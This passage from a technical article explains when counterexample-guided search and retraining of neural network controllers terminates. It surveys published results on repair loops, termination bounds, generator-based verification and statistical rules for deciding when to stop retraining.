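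minimize ℓ(θ) subject to S(θ, zᵢ) ≥ 0 for i = 1, …, N

The codes on the list are the failures found so far. The next search looks for a code where the new controller has S below zero. If it finds one, that code is added to the list and training starts again.

*A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) analyses this procedure for networks with ordinary inputs in place of latent codes. It proves that if the procedure ends, the result also solves the original problem. Removing constraints cannot raise the smallest achievable loss, so a controller that is best for the short list of constraints and also satisfies the full set is best for the full set.

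The proof assumes that the last search would have found a failure if one existed. Verification tools can guarantee this for small networks, but a gradient search through latent codes can miss failures. Even if it finds none, the controller may still fail on some of the generator's images.

### An example that never finishes

Boetius and colleagues give a simple example in which a model has one weight θ and one input x between 0 and 1. Its output θ − x must never be negative, so the model is safe once θ reaches 1. The loss is |θ|, so retraining picks the smallest θ that passes on every counterexample found so far.

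Training starts at θ = 0, where every input above 0 fails. The first search happens to return x = 1/6, and retraining sets θ to 1/6. The next three searches return 1/4, 3/10 and 1/3, and in general the search in round N returns 1/2 − 1/(N + 2).

| Round | Counterexample | θ after retraining | Share of inputs that still fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/6 | 0.167 | 83% |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.250 | 75% |
| 3 | 3/10 | 0.300 | 70% |
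| 10 | 5/12 | 0.417 | 58% |
| 100 | 25/51 | 0.490 | 51% |

Every counterexample is a real failure and every retraining fixes it, yet θ never exceeds 1/2, and at least half of the inputs still fail no matter how many rounds are run. If the search had returned the worst input, x = 1, the repair would have been finished in one round.

The sequence is contrived. If the search picked a failing input at random each time, the remaining share of failures would halve in an average round, leaving about 0.1% of the original share after ten rounds, though never exactly zero. The process gets stuck only if the search keeps returning mild failures. A search that starts from ordinary images and stops at the first failure it finds probably comes closest to this in practice.

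With a learned generator, the code with the lowest S may well produce an artifact, which is a drawback of the obvious remedy of searching for the worst failure.

### What the theorems cover

Whether the procedure must end depends on the model, the inputs and the search:

| Model | Inputs | Search returns | Must it end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | Bounded, with flat sides | The worst failure | Yes |
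| Single neuron | A box | The worst failure | Yes |
| Neural network | Bounded | The worst failure | Unknown |
| Neural network | Unbounded | The worst failure | No |
| Any of these | Any | Any failure | No |

For a linear model, the worst input always lies at a corner of the allowed region. Once a corner is on the list, retraining keeps it safe, so the search can't find it again. A ten-dimensional box has 1,024 corners, so there are at most 1,024 rounds. The same argument works for a single neuron, because its output only rises or only falls as any one input increases.

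With unbounded inputs, there may always be another failure farther out. In an example from Boetius and colleagues, part of the network computes a straight line in x that must stay above a fixed level. If the line slopes downward, retraining can raise it above the level at every counterexample found so far without making it less steep, so it still drops below the level at some larger x. A flat line would solve the problem, but nothing in the loss favors one.

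The Gaussian codes of diffusion models and VAEs are unbounded, so in principle these generators belong in the unbounded row. An engineer can move them into the bounded row by limiting the search to a certain distance. Whether the process ends is still an open question for a neural network with bounded inputs. Its worst input can lie anywhere inside the region and can move whenever the weights change, so counting corners does not help. The proof for unbounded inputs does not apply either, because counterexamples in a bounded region cannot get arbitrarily large.

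In practice, the missing guarantee has mattered less than the theory might suggest. Boetius and colleagues repaired several kinds of small network, including 50 cases with a classifier of handwritten digits and 34 with networks for avoiding aircraft collisions. They compared a verifier that returns the worst failure with one that stops at the first it finds. On these two kinds of network, the first-failure version usually needed more rounds but less time overall, because each search was shorter. Some repairs failed with both versions, but the experiments showed no particular weakness in stopping at the first failure. On the digit classifier, it was faster still to run a fast gradient search and use the verifier only once that search found no more failures.

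*Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) extends the procedure to controllers trained by trial and error. Here too, the procedure is not guaranteed to end, though if it uses a verifier and does end, the resulting controller is safe.

A later theorem guarantees an end for a very restricted kind of controller. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues, 2026) divides the vehicle's possible states into finitely many cells and gives each cell one action from a finite list. The method computes which states the vehicle can reach. If some are unsafe, it works backward to the latest point where a different action would have avoided the danger, and changes the action in the cells concerned. Because the cells and actions are finite, so is the number of possible controllers, and the proof shows that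 the repairs cannot keep eliminating controllers forever. The method ends with either a proof of safety or the answer "unknown".

The theorem does not help much with cameras. Even an 8-by-16-pixel image in pure black and white has 2¹²⁸ possible versions, so a list of cells for images would be finite but too long to use. Kresse and colleagues also change individual cells instead of retraining, and they note that methods based on fine-tuning have no guarantee of ending.

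Their experiments include such methods for comparison. In one task, a car must not hit the car ahead. A loop of verifying, retraining on the failures and verifying again proved all five controllers safe, in about 25 seconds with one verifier and half an hour with another. However, its labels were unusually good because the researchers supplied the exact set of states from which braking can still prevent a crash, which determined when the car should brake fully. A different method, which fine-tuned by reinforcement learning without that information, still produced crashes at all ten checkpoints in each of five runs.

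### How many rounds a margin allows

In the θ − x example, retraining moves θ only just far enough to pass. If it always left a margin of 0.1, by setting θ to at least x + 0.1, each round would raise θ by more than 0.1, and the repair would finish within ten rounds whichever failures the search found. The same idea limits the number of rounds when the search is over latent codes. The argument below is elementary and is not a published theorem.

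Let the codes fill the cube [−1, 1]^d, and measure the distance between two codes by their largest difference in any one number. The argument needs two assumptions:

- After each retraining, the controller is safe by a margin of at least m on every old failure, so S(θ, zᵢ) ≥ m.
- Safety is L-Lipschitz in the code. Moving z by a distance r changes S by at most Lr, for every controller that the training produces.

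A new failure z has S(θ, z) < 0, while every old failure zᵢ now has S of at least m. The two values differ by more than m, so the codes must be more than m/L apart. Now center a small cube with sides of length m/L on one failure from each round. These cubes cannot overlap, and they all fit inside a cube with sides of 2 + m/L. Comparing volumes gives

N (m/L)^d ≤ (2 + m/L)^d

and therefore

N ≤ (1 + 2L/m)^d

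where N is the number of rounds that find a failure.

With L/m = 5, the limit is 11^d rounds. This is 121 rounds for Katz and colleagues' runway generator, which has two latent numbers, and about 26 billion for Ma and colleagues' generator, which has ten. The limit is a worst case, and one retraining may fix a large region of codes at once. Still, the argument proves that the process ends, but for most generators the limit is too high to be a useful guide to when.

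In practice, repeated search and retraining may not end. Ordinary training lowers the average loss but does not enforce a margin on each old failure, and a network can forget cases it had learned. Some failures may also be impossible to fix. If an artifact hides the centerline, no controller can steer correctly from that image, and the same failure will come back every round.

The Lipschitz constant L may be very large or grow with retraining. A tiny change in an image can switch a controller from following the centerline to following another marking, so S can drop sharply between neighboring codes. Retraining makes S change even more steeply if the network memorizes its failures, because it becomes safe at those exact codes but stays unsafe right beside them.

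The dimension is also usually larger than the length of the code. The search often chooses the starting position and heading, which adds two dimensions. If it can choose a new two-number code at each of 30 steps, the codes alone have 60 dimensions, and the limit rises to about 3 × 10⁶². Finally, the argument holds only if the generator stays fixed. If engineers update the generator between rounds, S changes, and a code that was safe by a margin before the update may produce a different image afterward.

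### Cycles that researchers have measured

*Learning Distributed Controllers for V-Formation* (Roy, Smolka and colleagues, 2020) contains one of the clearest round-by-round records of repeated search and retraining, although its controller uses no images. Seven simulated flying agents start at random positions and must form a V. Each agent runs the same small neural network on the positions and velocities of all seven. The network learned by imitating a much slower planner that controls all the agents together.

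After each round of training, the researchers run the network from 10,000 random starts. A run fails if the agents have not formed a V after 50 steps. The researchers take the first k states from each failed run, use the planner to solve the task from each of them, and add the solutions to the training data. They leave out the later states because a good controller would never reach most of them. They stop when the success rate no longer rises.

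| Retraining round | Success rate, k = 10 | Success rate, k = 35 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.08% | 90.08% |
| 1 | 91.10% | 93.02% |
| 2 | 92.22% | 93.88% |
| 3 | 92.91% | 94.51% |
| 4 | 93.04% | 95.16% |
| 5 | 93.04% | 95.16% |

With k = 35, the failure rate fell from 9.9% to 4.8% and then stopped falling. The process ended with hundreds of known failures remaining, and more rounds on the same network would probably not have helped much.

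In all four experiments, the last two success rates agree to two decimals. That would be very unlikely if every set of 10,000 starts were new, because chance alone typically changes the rate by about 0.3 points between two new sets. This variation also makes the stopping rule unreliable, since one unlucky set could end the process while the controller is still improving.

Roy and colleagues also trained a network on about 1.1 million ordinary examples, roughly as many as the k = 35 network had received in total, a comparison missing from most studies of retraining on failures. This network reached only 90.51%. Tripling the ordinary data had added less than half a percentage point, while the failure data added five. With 15 agents, more than either network had trained on, the failure-trained network succeeded 84% of the time and the other 75%. The failure-trained network went through several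 rounds of training, however, which may account for part of the gap. The planner supplied the correct action for every state, so a generator could not introduce wrong labels into this cycle.

In robotics, the generator often changes from round to round. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *VLAW*, alternate between improving a world model and improving a robot policy. Each round has four steps:

1. Run the policy 50 times on a real robot for each of five kinds of task, such as stacking blocks or scooping peanuts, and record which runs succeed.
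2. Fine-tune the world model on all the real runs so far, including the failures, mixed with its original training data.
3. Run the policy inside the world model to generate 500 videos per kind of task. A vision-language model keeps those that it judges successful with a probability above 0.8.
4. Fine-tune the policy on the successful runs, both real and generated.

Unlike the latent searches, the procedure uses failures to train the world model on what failure looks like, and it trains the policy only on successes. Many of these successes begin from the first image of a real run that failed, so the policy learns how the same scene could have gone well.

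The average success rates on the real robot were:

| Training | Before | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real and generated successes | 46.0% | 74.4% | 86.8% |
| Real successes only | 46.0% | 64.8% | 75.2% |

Each figure comes from 250 trials, so the final gap of 11.6 points is too large to be due to chance. The failure rate roughly halved in each round, from 54% to 26% and then 13%. Guo and colleagues stopped after two rounds, which is too few to show where the improvement would level off.

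Fine-tuning on the real runs also made the world model better at predicting failures. The researchers used it to replay 50 recorded sequences of robot commands, 20 of which had failed in reality. A world model fine-tuned only on expert demonstrations showed 11 of the 20 failures as successes. After fine-tuning on the policy's own runs as well, it showed only one as a success, but the number of real successes it wrongly predicted as failures rose from two to four out of 30.

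When Chen and colleagues tried to reproduce the procedure, the success rate fell in both rounds. Their robots and tasks differed from those in the original study, so the two results do not directly contradict each other. But none of the theorems applies once the generator changes, and the procedure does not ensure that another round will help.

Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024), in *RADIUM*, designed their method around the fact that failures go out of date. Once a policy has changed, its old failures reveal little about its remaining weaknesses, and an engineer who tests only on those may become overconfident. Their method therefore keeps a population of policies and a population of failures and updates them in turn. It draws conditions φ, such as the movements of other cars, with a probability proportional to

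p₀(φ) exp(−[J* − J(θ, φ)]₊)

Here p₀ is how common the condition is, J is the cost of the run, and J* is the cost at which a run counts as a failure. The bracket is close to zero once J exceeds J*, so conditions that cause failure keep roughly their natural probability and milder ones become less likely. Exceeding the threshold by a wide margin adds almost nothing to a condition's probability, which keeps the failures varied and makes the search less likely to favor extreme conditions. A similar formula for policies favors those that stay close to the original and avoid high costs on the current failures.

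The method runs for a fixed number of rounds. Dawson and colleagues prove that a simplified version returns policies that follow a known distribution, which favors policies that rarely fail. This is a kind of convergence, but it does not mean that failures disappear. Individual policies and failures can keep changing indefinitely while their overall distribution stays the same.

The tests include four kinds of task in which the robot steers by camera, using a renderer that the researchers wrote so that gradients could pass through it. On 1,000 fresh random conditions per task, the method achieved low failure rates. Part of the improvement came from caution. In the highway task, the car is supposed to overtake two others, but the repaired policy avoided this risky maneuver. If repeated search and retraining counts only failures, it can end with a controller that is safe because it no longer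 performs its task.

The researchers then ran the highway task on a real one-tenth-scale car with a depth camera. The repaired policy failed a fifth as often as the original over 20 random conditions. This is rare evidence that an image-based controller repaired on simulated failures does better on a real vehicle. But with only 20 trials, chance could easily explain the difference if, for example, the original failed five times and the repaired policy once. The simulated images also came from a hand-written renderer, so the result doesn't show what effect a learned generator's errors would have.

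### Keeping the generator in the training loop

Ma and colleagues avoid the question of when to stop collecting failures by never building a list of them. The generator stays connected to the controller throughout training, and the loss penalizes wide bounds from a verification tool, as described earlier. For a given starting state, let u and l be the upper and lower bounds on the vehicle's distance from the center of its lane over K steps. The safety part of the loss is

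(|u| + |l|) / (K − 1)

Training pulls both bounds toward the center. It starts with short runs (small K) and gradually lengthens them, because the bounds on a long run are too loose at first to guide training. It picks states from a queue of difficult cases, with a probability that grows exponentially with how bad their bounds are.

A controller trained this way cannot memorize a few bad codes, because the loss never refers to individual codes. Training on the three driving and taxiing tasks simply runs for 100 epochs. No theorem guarantees that every state will be safe by then, so the researchers measure how far they got. They draw 2,000 starting states at random and count those for which the tool can prove safety over K steps. With 95% confidence, the true share of safe starting states is at least

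(share proved safe) − √(ln(2/0.05) / (2 × 2,000))

The square root is about 0.03, so even if all 2,000 states passed, the formula would guarantee only that at least 97% of states are safe. The guarantee is this weak partly because the formula has to work for any count. A bound made for the case where every state passes would put the share of unsafe states below 0.15%.

In all four test settings, the guaranteed share was higher than with three other methods for training safe controllers. The fourth setting was a simulated drone with images of 64 by 64 pixels, compared with 8 by 16 in the other three. One of the other methods could not train a controller for the drone because it requires verifying the controller on every possible image. Restricting the proof to images a generator can produce makes the problem manageable.

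The same restriction limits the guarantee, which holds in the real world only if the generator can come close to every real image. Ma and colleagues tested this by searching for the latent code that best matched each of a set of held-out images. The average error fell quickly as they gave the generator more latent dimensions. But the guarantee depends on the worst match, and the average can be low even if the generator cannot reproduce a few of the images at all. The requirement in the taxiing task also seems loose, since it appears to let the aircraft stray 12.5 m from the centerline, more than eight times Boeing's limit.

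Modern video generators are too slow for this approach. In the taxiing task, even replacing the GAN with a diffusion model lowered both the controller's performance and the guaranteed share. Engineers who use larger generators will have to search, retrain and decide when to stop.

### When to stop

The simplest rule is to stop retraining when a search finds no more failures, but a weak search misses failures, so retraining stops too early. A better rule adds a test on random runs that no search has influenced. The engineer draws starting states and latent codes from fixed distributions, runs the retrained controller once on each, and counts the failures.

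If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still compatible with a clean test at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With 300 clean runs, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 1%. Lowering that limit to 0.1% takes 3,000 clean runs. A single failure in 300 runs raises the limit to about 1.6%.

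Testing after every round weakens this guarantee. A controller that fails in 1% of runs has about a 5% chance of passing a 300-run test by luck. If ten rounds of retraining achieve nothing and the engineer runs a fresh test after each, the chance of passing at least one is about 40%. To keep that chance near 5%, each of the ten tests must have about 530 runs without a failure instead of 300. Each test also needs new runs. If failures from a test are used in the next round of training, that test cannot be used again.

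Random runs can also miss a rare failure that a proof would catch. In one of Kresse and colleagues' tasks, a simulated car completed 1,000 random runs without a failure, which puts its failure rate below 0.3%. Their verification tool still found a possible violation three steps into a run. This might have been a real but rare failure, or the tool's bounds might have been too loose.

More importantly, the 1% applies only to that generator and to the distribution of codes in the test. If dusk makes up 2% of the generated images and 15% of real taxiing, a controller that always fails at dusk and never fails otherwise would fail 2% of the time in the test and 15% of the time on the runway.

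Continuing until the generator produces no failures can be a mistake, because most of the failures left in the last rounds may be artifacts. A safer rule is to keep a second set of tests, on real images or in an independent simulator, and to stop when the results on that set level off. Guo and colleagues' procedure already includes a similar check, because each round begins with 250 runs on the real robot. If success on those runs drops, the engineer can go back to the previous policy before training on another batch of generated videos.
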